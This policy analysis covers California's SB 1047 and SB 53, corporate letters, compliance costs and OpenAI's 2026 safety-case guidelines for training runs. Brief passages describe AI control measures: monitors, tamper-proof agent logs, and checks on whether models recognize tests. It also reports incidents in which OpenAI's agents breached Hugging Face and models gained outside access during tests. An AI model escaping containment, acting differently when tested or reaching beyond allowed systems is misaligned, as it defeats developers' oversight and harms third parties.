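Safety cases, which OpenAI proposed for its own training runs in September 2026, come from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A test result can be evidence in such an argument, but the developer must also explain why the evidence is sufficient. To claim that a model can't escape from its test environment, for example, the developer might show that the environment has no internet connection, that attempts to break out have failed and that someone will notice the next attempt. If any of these turns out to be wrong, the developer has to reconsider the claim.

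Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. A good safety case, in its view, should still be clear and checkable, and ideally limit the probability of catastrophe. It thought a complete safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

OpenAI took up the idea after the Hugging Face breach. In August 2026, it kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. It wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and said structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any such run at the frontier. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI called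 that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complexity.

The guidelines cover the model's training, the barriers around it and the systems that monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that developers should track whether models recognize tests and set levels of recognition that would block progress. They should also store records of agents' activity so that nobody, including an agent, can alter them. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines, described an approval process in which a colleague would write a dissent identifying weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run.

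| | SB 1047's final text | OpenAI's 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | Before the initial training of a covered model | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues |
| Main document | A plan for managing critical harm over the model's life | An argument, with evidence, about the risks of the run |
| Who challenges it | An outside auditor, once a year | A dissenting colleague, with access for auditors |
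| Who can stop the work | A court, at the Attorney General's request | Any of the senior leaders who review it |
| What the public sees | A redacted SSP and audit report | Findings after serious incidents |

OpenAI's proposal is stricter about evidence than SB 1047 was. Under the bill, a developer had to write its plan before it had a model to test, and could then begin training without a government agency's permission, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out. OpenAI's safety case would come later, when the company could use results from earlier runs to assess the model, and its leaders would have to approve the safety case before the next run went ahead. A very large reinforcement learning run might have counted as a new covered model under SB 1047 and required a new plan, but smaller runs would not have.

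SB 1047 was stricter about accountability than OpenAI's guidelines. The senior leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, which wants the model and can rewrite the guidelines. The guidelines are also narrower than the bill, because they cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could oversee these decisions. These changes extended the checks to deployment but kept them inside the organization.

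OpenAI's proposal makes it harder to argue that SB 1047's pre-training requirements were impossible to meet, because writing a plan with a testing procedure is easier than defending a safety case for each training run. But OpenAI made the proposal after two more years of experience and a serious accident, and it still did not claim that it could produce safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

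In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, TheZvi welcomed the guidelines as far better than existing practice but doubted that following all of them would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted attempted misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, about when GovOps's first binding rules for auditors would have been due.

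## What compliance would have cost

Neither company estimated in dollars what complying with SB 1047 would cost. In July, Dempsey told lawmakers that Anthropic had found its own safety policy "a reasonable burden" for a company able to train a covered model. In August, Amodei described the amended bill as "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Kwon, writing for OpenAI, predicted that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

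Anthropic's claim was about the money and staff time a developer would spend obeying the law, while Kwon's was about the effect on California's economy. A developer would also have risked fines, damages and court orders if something went wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI could both have been right, because a law that costs developers little to obey can still frighten investors.

### Staff, records and audits

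Anthropic's claims were more limited than they sound. Dempsey was describing a policy that the company had written for itself and could change. Amodei did judge the bill, but Anthropic called the burden feasible "in light of the importance of averting catastrophic misuse", so someone who doubted the danger could accept his view of the work involved and still think it too much. The company also had an interest in calling the burden feasible, because it had already paid for a safety policy and a law that made its rivals pay for one would have reduced its disadvantage.

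A developer with a frontier safety framework already did some of what the bill's final text required. The bill would have added tasks such as a yearly audit, a signed compliance statement and incident reports within 72 hours. The developer would also have had to keep its test records until five years after withdrawing the model, and run an anonymous complaints system with monthly updates to complainants and quarterly reports to directors.

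Security costs are harder to estimate. Protecting a model against expert, well-funded hackers could cost far more than the paperwork, but a company that has spent $100 million on a model has its own reasons to stop people from stealing it.

The closest the three letters come to a compliance figure is Dempsey's warning that the July whistleblower rules might cover thousands, or even hundreds of thousands, of contractors and their employees at large developers. The August amendments removed much of that burden.

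*Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), an Encina Advisors study critical of SB 1047, reported an average wage of $215,968 in the Californian research industry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. As a rough estimate, if compliance required twenty extra employees at that wage, their pay would cost about $4.3 million a year. If benefits, lawyers and the audit brought the total to $10 million, compliance would cost a tenth as much as a $100 million training run, or a hundredth as much as a $1 billion run.

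The number of employees is a guess. But much of the work would have cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so the burden would have been heaviest for companies just above the threshold. A company planning to spend $105 million on training would have had a reason to spend $99 million instead to stay below it.

Government analysts have estimated what it would cost the state to oversee AI companies, which is separate from what compliance would cost the companies. A 2025 analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature found that the bill would probably cost the Department of Justice a few million dollars a year. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature on budgets, reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing certain frontier AI companies. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year,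 mostly paid for by fees, assessments and penalties. If six developers split a $30 million bill equally, each would pay $5 million. Lawmakers had spared developers such fees under SB 1047 by eliminating the Frontier Model Division.

### Fines, damages and delays

SB 1047 would have capped fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat at 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The maximum fine would therefore have risen with the cost of training compute.

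| Cost of training compute | First violation | Each later violation | One first and two later violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million | $350 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $700 million |

A court could have imposed much less, but the final text set no overall limit on a developer's fines. It capped fines on computing providers and auditors at $10 million for related violations.

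For a careful developer, the expected cost of fines would probably have been small. If the developer of a $1 billion model had a 1 percent chance each year of a first violation serious enough for a fine, the expected cost would be $1 million a year, even if the court imposed the maximum. That is about what five people would earn at Encina's average wage.

The limit also depended little on how much damage a violation caused. For a first violation involving a $100 million model, it was $10 million whether the damage was $1 million or $10 billion.

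After a catastrophe, damages would have mattered much more than the fine. The Attorney General could have sought both, along with punitive damages and legal fees. Damages of $500 million, the lowest dollar figure for critical harm, would have been 50 times the maximum fine for a first violation involving a $100 million model. The final text doesn't specify whose losses the Attorney General could have recovered.

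Some of this exposure existed without SB 1047, because victims could already sue for negligence. In its August 2 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that existing law limits software developers' liability, since their contracts with users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. That argument is reasonable for ordinary software failures, but most critical harms would involve deaths or property damage, and many victims would have no contract with the developer.

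Two other clauses would have made liability harder to escape. A developer could not have used its terms of service to shift its liability under the bill to customers. A court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability. That would have made it risky to place a dangerous model in a subsidiary with too few assets to pay damages.

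Delay might have been the largest legal cost for a company that had hurt nobody. If a developer expected a new model to earn $1 billion a year, a 30-day injunction would have postponed or eliminated about $82 million of revenue, roughly eight times the maximum first fine for a $100 million model. The Attorney General would first have had to persuade a judge, but the possible loss helps explain why Amodei still worried about injunctions after lawmakers had restricted fines.

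### Would start-ups have paid?

Andreessen Horowitz had invested in nearly 100 AI developers. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups most because they would have to hire expensive outside counsel, while big companies have plenty of lawyers. He also expected lawyers to tell founders to list every conceivable risk in their certificates to the state, which would make the certificates less informative.

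Supporters replied that the bill would affect few start-ups. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, his office said the bill's duties would not apply to start-ups developing less powerful models. Amodei likewise told Newsom that the bill would largely exempt smaller companies.

The $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of one model. Ramaswamy considered it largely meaningless because many start-ups had already raised more than that to train their models, but a start-up with $150 million could spend $60 million on computing for its main model, use the rest for salaries, data and other experiments, and remain exempt. Encina repeated Andreessen Horowitz's question about whether researchers' salaries and the cost of acquiring data would count toward the $100 million, which they would not under the final text.

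He also counted three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. In the bill, 3 × 10^25 operations was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. According to Wiener, no model had yet reached the main threshold, so none of the three could have been a fine-tuned version of a covered model.

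Ramaswamy compared the bill's thresholds to export controls from the 1990s, which restricted sales of supercomputers slower than today's smartphones. The comparison fits a limit based only on computing power much better than it fits the bill, which also had a dollar minimum.

His objection is more convincing for start-ups that do spend more than $100 million on computing for one model. Such a company is hardly a small business, but it may have few employees and little revenue. Lawmakers later addressed this problem in SB 53 by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

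Start-ups that adapt other companies' models faced less risk from the final bill than from the July version, which Ramaswamy was criticizing. He complained that the July rules on fine-tuning applied no matter how much the tuning cost. Lawmakers addressed this in August by adding a $10 million minimum.

Start-ups below the bill's thresholds would have owed no duties to the state, but they could still have faced an indirect cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill could discourage small companies from using open-source models to compete with larger ones. If the bill had led Meta to stop publishing its best models, these start-ups might have had to pay for closed ones. The Markup reported in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* that people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 300 million times, so many businesses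 could have faced this cost.

The Chamber of Commerce did not estimate that cost. It reported that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI to increase profits, but many of them may have used closed products such as ChatGPT. A useful estimate would also need to include how much better the withheld models were than the open ones still available, and what customers would pay for a replacement.

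### The Encina forecast

Encina made the boldest prediction about California's economy, concluding in an August 12 study that SB 1047 would cause "substantial portions" of the state's AI-related industries to close or move away. CalChamber, which opposed the bill, publicized the forecast in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) on August 21, the date of the Amodei and Kwon letters.

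Encina acknowledged that it couldn't easily quantify the loss because the industry was too young. Its study includes no survey of companies, estimate of compliance costs or model of when a developer would leave. It mostly describes the size of the industry and infers that California had a lot to lose. That is true, but lawmakers couldn't use it to judge how likely the loss was.

The employment figures also cover much more than the bill does. They are for an official category, research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, which had 3,496 workplaces and 111,259 employees in California in 2023. Encina estimated that these employees paid $1.86 billion in state income tax, or about $16,700 each. If 5,000 of them left, the state would lose about $84 million a year. The loss could be larger because AI researchers often earn more than the average, but Encina gave no reason to expect 5,000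 departures or any other number.

The study also contains an arithmetic mistake. It says that California's capital gains tax revenue rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years and calls this a 32 percent increase, when it is about 132 percent. The mistake doesn't affect the prediction, which Encina did not calculate from the tax figures.

### Reasons to leave and reasons to stay

Ramaswamy offered some evidence that technology companies do leave California. He mentioned that Apple, HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters or built major facilities in other states, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. But he didn't show that technology regulation had caused any of the companies to move. According to one newspaper headline he cited, Hewlett Packard Enterprise moved to Houston to save costs and recruit talent.

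According to Encina, AI start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area received $27.4 billion in 2023, more than half of the worldwide total, and California was home to 32 of the 50 private AI companies that Forbes considered most promising. Encina used these figures to show how much the state could lose, but they also suggest why companies might stay, since a developer that left would move away from many of the engineers and investors it needed.

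In July 2024, Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had predicted that everyone would leave. "That did not happen," he said. This precedent is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of an exodus. It is weaker evidence of what SB 1047 would have cost, because handling personal data differs greatly from answering for a catastrophe. Wiener was defending his own bill. A few companies could also have left or chosen to expand elsewhere without causing an exodus.

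Fortune (2024) reported Wiener's view that leaving California would not free a developer from the law. Ramaswamy had argued that it would, because the July text did not make doing business in the state a condition of coverage, and courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders.

The final text did not settle this disagreement. It defined developers by the models they trained, without mentioning where they were based or did business. If a Texas company had done all its training in Texas but offered the model to Californians, a court might have enforced the rules on releasing a model but hesitated to enforce the duties that applied before training. Moving out of California could then have removed some of the costs but not others.

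Ramaswamy also argued that SB 1047 would unconstitutionally burden commerce between states. This fits poorly with his claim that developers could escape the bill by leaving California, since a law that applied only within the state would put little burden on companies elsewhere. The bill could hardly have had both effects to the extent he feared, though a lawyer can reasonably make both arguments in case one fails.

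Like Lofgren, Ramaswamy feared that developers would withhold their models from California. Besides Meta, he cited Apple, which had held back AI products in the European Union. When the Legislative Analyst's Office assessed the ballot measure in 2026, it wrote that companies might change their research or investment in California, but that this was uncertain.

### SB 53 as a partial test

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. Anthropic had endorsed it after considering the lessons of SB 1047. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows why experience with it cannot fully settle the 2024 argument.

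| | SB 1047's final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
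| Maximum fine for a developer's safety violation | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Harm or imminent threat needed for a fine | Yes | No |

SB 53 leaves out the requirements most likely to create large legal costs. It also lets developers put the required information about a new model in its system card, which many of them already publish. Large developers have additional work, including regularly sending California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

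OpenAI's May 2026 compliance document covered both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, which suggests that companies can reuse some of their compliance work. Different laws may still require different tests or reports, but when their requirements overlap, a company can give two regulators much of the same material. A patchwork of laws would then cost less than Kwon's letter implied.

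Another burden is having to answer accusations, as OpenAI did when it disputed a claim that it broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. This takes time, and a company's reputation may suffer even if it has done nothing wrong. But the possible fine is small. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a developer's yearly revenue, because SB 53 allows fines only against developers with revenue above $500 million.

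In one respect, SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 would have been, because a large developer that ignores its own published framework can face a fine even if nobody is in danger.

If developers stay in California under SB 53, that will be only weak evidence against the 2024 predictions that SB 1047 would drive them out, because they might be willing to publish a framework but not to accept a duty of care backed by damages. If they leave because of SB 53, the predictions will look much stronger, since SB 1047, the heavier bill, would presumably have driven away at least as many. Researchers would need to separate the effect of the law from the effects of taxes, housing costs and the availability of engineers.

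Illinois's SB 315 may provide a better test of SB 1047's audit requirement, because it also requires yearly outside audits. OpenAI supported that law in 2026, which suggests it doesn't consider the cost of an audit prohibitive. But SB 315 creates no civil liability, so it can't show how developers would have responded to SB 1047's damages.

By early 2027, SB 53 requires California to begin publishing yearly summaries of safety incidents, from the Office of Emergency Services, and of whistleblower reports, from the Attorney General. The summaries don't have to include what companies spent on compliance.

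## Whether states should have waited for Congress

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the federal government was, in principle, the better regulator of frontier AI. OpenAI's Kwon concluded that California should leave regulation to the federal government. In a letter to Governor Newsom dated the same day as Kwon's, Anthropic's Amodei wrote that national security issues "might be best handled at the federal level", but he doubted that Congress would act "in the necessary window of time". The companies therefore disagreed mainly about what California should do until Congress passed a law.

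Neither man estimated the odds that Congress would act. Amodei's range for when serious misuse might occur presumably ended in August 2027. If Congress had a one-in-three chance each year of passing a frontier safety law, the chance of having no law would be 44 percent after two years and 30 percent after three. Someone who took the danger as seriously as Amodei did would want some protection in the meantime, unless a state law would be very burdensome or hard to replace.

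In July, Anthropic's Dempsey asked lawmakers to exclude authorized military and intelligence operations from the bill because he thought they should be debated at the federal level. He didn't apply this reasoning to a developer's duty to stop customers from building weapons. The national security argument made by OpenAI's Kwon covered both that duty and military operations.

### What SB 1047 already left to Washington

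Under section 22609 of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill's duties do not apply to the extent that federal law preempts them. The clause changed little legally, because valid federal law already overrides conflicting state law under the U.S. Constitution, but it made clear that the Legislature was not trying to keep Congress out.

The bill also relied on federal expertise. GovOps's safety guidance and audit rules had to be consistent, at a minimum, with guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers also had to consider the federal guidance. When GovOps updated the computing thresholds, it had to consider similar federal thresholds.

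Amodei told Newsom that the institute would probably publish guidance on national security risks, which California could use in its own regulations. If the institute had published a good test for whether a model could help make a biological weapon, GovOps could have built on it without hiring a team of weapons experts. That would have answered much of Kwon's concern that states would compete with Washington for scarce talent.

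Section 22609 would have yielded to a federal law that replaced California's rules, but also to one that stopped states from regulating AI without setting any rules of its own. Preemption is therefore less reassuring than Saunders and Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employees, had suggested, because they assumed that Congress would replace California's rules.

### Where Newsom disagreed with both companies

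In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected OpenAI's main argument. He held that California had a role in regulating the technology's "potential national security implications". He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that any such approach had to be based on evidence and science.

He also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. This put him closer to Anthropic than to OpenAI, but his call for "proactive guardrails" fits poorly with Dempsey's July proposal, which generally would not have let the state judge a safety plan until after a catastrophe.

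Newsom and Anthropic disagreed about which models to regulate. Amodei had accepted the bill's thresholds because they applied to large developers and mostly exempted small ones. Newsom thought that covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A law that addressed his concern would have to cover more companies, including some of the start-ups that the bill's opponents wanted to protect.

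He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This is a sensible objection to a law about hiring software, where the danger depends on how an employer uses it. It is weaker against SB 1047, because the same model can write one customer's emails and answer another customer's questions about pathogens. The developer's intended use is a poor guide to what the second customer could do with it.

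In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible, because a law based on what models can do would cover a dangerous small model and exempt a harmless large one. But officials can't test every model, so they need a way to choose which to examine first, and training cost is a crude but usable guide.

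Newsom cited the AI Safety Institute's work as an example of the evidence he wanted. Kwon had cited the same institute to argue that California should leave regulation to the federal government, while Amodei had cited it to argue that California could regulate competently.

### Whether the letters influenced the veto

Newsom's message does not mention either letter or either company. Amodei had written to him directly, and Kwon had sent him a copy of OpenAI's letter, but that does not show what he read or how much weight he gave it. Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but publicly rejected OpenAI's main reason for opposing it. He shared Anthropic's view that the danger was real and that the state could act, but not its favorable judgment of the bill.

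Many others were trying to persuade Newsom. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, and eight members of Congress had asked him for a veto. Because so many people asked for the same thing, the veto can't show that any one of them was decisive. Newsom also wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a figure that appears in the Encina study but not in Anthropic's or OpenAI's letter.

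Newsom may have defended California's authority in public while giving way to companies that opposed the bill. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while the bill could still be amended. Records of meetings or staff memos might show who persuaded Newsom. Without them, it is reasonable to say that OpenAI's opposition made a veto politically easier and that Anthropic's letter made it harder to claim, though Newsom did not, that no leading developer could accept the bill.

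### What happened to the federal measures

In OpenAI's letter, Kwon cited executive action and bills in Congress as evidence of federal progress. None had produced a binding federal safety law by early October 2026.

| Measure | Why Kwon cited it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI, October 2023 | Thought it would help standardize safety work | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
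| U.S. AI Safety Institute | Considered it a source of technical expertise | The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Wanted congressional backing for the institute | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| CREATE AI Act | Wanted wider access to research resources | Lapsed in January 2025, then returned as a new bill |

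The executive order and the institute both depended on the president, so a new administration could revoke the order and redirect the institute. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the institute a firmer legal basis.

The institute fared better than the order. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, noted that the company had formally committed to working with CAISI on testing its models for abilities relevant to national security (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). By July 2026, he was asking for legislation to strengthen CAISI, much as Kwon had supported congressional backing for its predecessor two years earlier.

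The federal government also has powers that no state has. In 2026, Anthropic announced that the federal government had issued an export control directive suspending all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. This supports Kwon's point that export controls give federal officials a special role. But an order aimed at particular models doesn't set testing or publication requirements for other developers.

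### Attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Amodei opposed the moratorium in a New York Times essay, arguing that it was too blunt and that Congress should set a transparency standard. The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Section 22609 could not have protected Californians from a federal law like the moratorium. If SB 1047 and the moratorium had both taken effect, California would probably have had to stop enforcing much of the bill, with no comparable federal duties to replace it. The Senate vote also suggests why Amodei doubted Congress. Nearly every senator voted to leave the states free to act, but Congress passed no safety standard of its own.

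In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law was invalid. Illinois still enacted SB 315 the following July.

### How SB 53 began

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and other experts to recommend a policy for frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group's June 2025 report did not endorse a particular bill but promoted a "trust, but verify" approach. Wiener used the group's recommendations to write SB 53.

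Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before they passed it. In September, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed changes meant to satisfy opponents: lawmakers had dropped outside audits that were due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Congress was still deadlocked on broad AI legislation, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* noted.

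SB 53, the law that Newsom signed, selects models by the computing used to train them, as SB 1047 did, so it has the gap he warned about in 2024. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Newsom may have been less concerned about this gap because SB 53 imposed lighter duties and had more modest stated aims.

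Anthropic's view of thresholds also moved closer to his. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the computing threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. Amodei had not raised that concern about SB 1047's thresholds.

### SB 53 and Anthropic's July 2024 proposal

SB 53 resembles Dempsey's proposal in many details, though it leaves out the part he considered most important.

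| Anthropic's July 2024 proposal | SB 53 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan whose contents the company chooses | Large developers must publish a framework covering ten subjects, but the law sets no standard for its quality | Mostly |
| Let the state act if a company ignores or misdescribes its plan | Requires large developers to follow their frameworks and bans materially false statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith | Yes |
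| Let the state act against an imminent catastrophic risk | Requires urgent reports of some incidents, but does not ban dangerous releases | Little |
| Make a developer share liability if a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | Creates no new liability for harm | No |
| Create no new regulator | Gives the work to existing state agencies | Yes |
| Let an agency raise the thresholds | Has an agency recommend changes to the Legislature | Partly |
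| Allow 15 days for incident reports | Allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Mostly |
| Protect only employees who report false statements or broken plans | Protects only employees who work on safety incidents, but also covers their reports of catastrophic dangers | Partly |
| Exclude authorized military and intelligence operations | Excludes lawful activity of the federal government | Yes |
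| Publish a redacted plan and keep the full text for five years | Requires developers to keep redacted information for five years | Yes |

Dempsey had called shared liability for catastrophes "the core of the proposal". SB 53 gives companies most of the freedom he wanted them to have but does not add the liability.

A victim's lawyer could still cite the Legislature's statements in the law that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" and that published safety frameworks are an industry best practice. A judge in an ordinary negligence case might consider those statements, but they are much weaker than a clause linking liability to the quality of a plan.

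SB 53 requires more disclosure than Dempsey proposed when a developer weakens its plan. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, though it can still lower its standards.

SB 53 also deals with federal regulation more carefully than section 22609 did. California's Office of Emergency Services can let a developer follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent, so the developer doesn't have to report the same incident twice. A developer that then breaks the federal rules also violates SB 53, and the state can still punish it.

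### What OpenAI asked of Newsom in 2025

OpenAI wanted a much broader exemption. In his August 2025 letter, written while SB 53 was before the Legislature, Lehane did not name the bill. He asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it signed similar commitments, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code.

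His strongest argument, like Kwon's, was about federal expertise. It would be wasteful for California to ask for a worse version of a test that federal experts had already run.

Lehane's proposal would have let a developer comply with state rules by signing a federal agreement. If a developer had agreed to let federal experts test whether its models could help with nuclear weapons, the letter's wording might have required California to accept that agreement in place of its rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, even if the agreement covered neither subject. The developer could also have negotiated the terms privately. The exemption for incident reports in SB 53, which Newsom signed, is a much narrower version of Lehane's idea.

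OpenAI (2025) published a post about the letter the next day, warning that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety". It counted about 1,000 state bills that year. The problem for frontier developers is smaller than that number suggests, because states introduce bills on many AI subjects and most never become law.

### New York, Illinois and OpenAI's change of course

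New York followed California with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark had said that the company had no official position and that the bill might hurt smaller companies. After Hochul signed a revised version, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, told The New York Times that the laws in California and New York should inspire Congress to build on them.

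OpenAI now lists the RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws it supports. But it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, before the bill passed, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version of SB 315 before it became law.

By July 2026, OpenAI was calling its new approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can then adopt. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) described the laws in California, New York and Illinois as aligned on the main elements: safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He still warned against a patchwork and said that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out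 highly technical reviews.

His account weakens Kwon's 2024 prediction. The first three state laws had not produced the conflicting rules Kwon feared, but they were less strict than SB 1047 and companies had helped shape them. If California had enacted a duty of reasonable care backed by damages, other states might have copied it or chosen something quite different.

OpenAI moved further toward supporting state regulation after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On August 21, 2026, two years after Kwon's letter, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents while developers were still training and testing their models.

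The Hugging Face breach shows why the request mattered. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 version would also have counted financial or property damage (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). If Hugging Face lost money, California would have had a stronger claim to a report under the earlier wording. The final law separately covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

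OpenAI had both a business interest and a safety interest in stricter rules. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller rivals would struggle to afford to meet them. He added that the protections might still be necessary.

On September 9, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and said that states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted. Amodei had told Newsom something similar in 2024. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that the Legislature had sent to Newsom, including SB 813, which would create a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would set rules for AI auditors.

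Eight weeks earlier, Lehane had warned states against highly technical reviews. He still preferred that Congress require independent assessments, but said California could help establish the rules without federal action. Lehane attributed OpenAI's support for some of the bills to a recent jump in AI capabilities. Anthropic's June 2026 framework had also called for mandatory outside review, which is compatible with SB 813 but isn't an endorsement of it.

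OpenAI's support for AB 1864 contrasts even more clearly with Kwon's 2024 letter, in which he wanted to leave biological weapons risks to the federal government. The bill would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards, making it harder for someone with instructions for a biological weapon to buy the materials. California would be using federal expertise in its own law, as Amodei had thought it could.

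### Federal action by the autumn of 2026

Washington became more active in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* recorded that the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on June 1. That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Administration officials were working on a system for testing the hacking abilities of the most capable models. In July, Lehane said officials were already testing models before they had finished designing the system, and he warned against "an undefined federal process".

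In September, Lehane asked Congress to pass a law before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents, but only for the few companies developing the most capable models. His request was much more specific than Kwon's 2024 request for "a clear set of AI policies". Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that it came after several incidents in which AI models had gained access to outside systems during tests.

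Congress had passed no such law by early October, so Amodei's doubt about its speed had been justified for just over two years, with less than a year left in the period he had named. Waiting had a drawback, because SB 1047 would generally have taken effect in January 2025, a year before SB 53, and would have demanded more. A defender of the veto could reply that the extra year produced a law that other states were willing to build on.

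State lawmakers were not satisfied with their own laws either. On September 3, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to agree on a pace for developing more powerful models, with independent verification. They wanted the agreement immediately, but not as a substitute for government action, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

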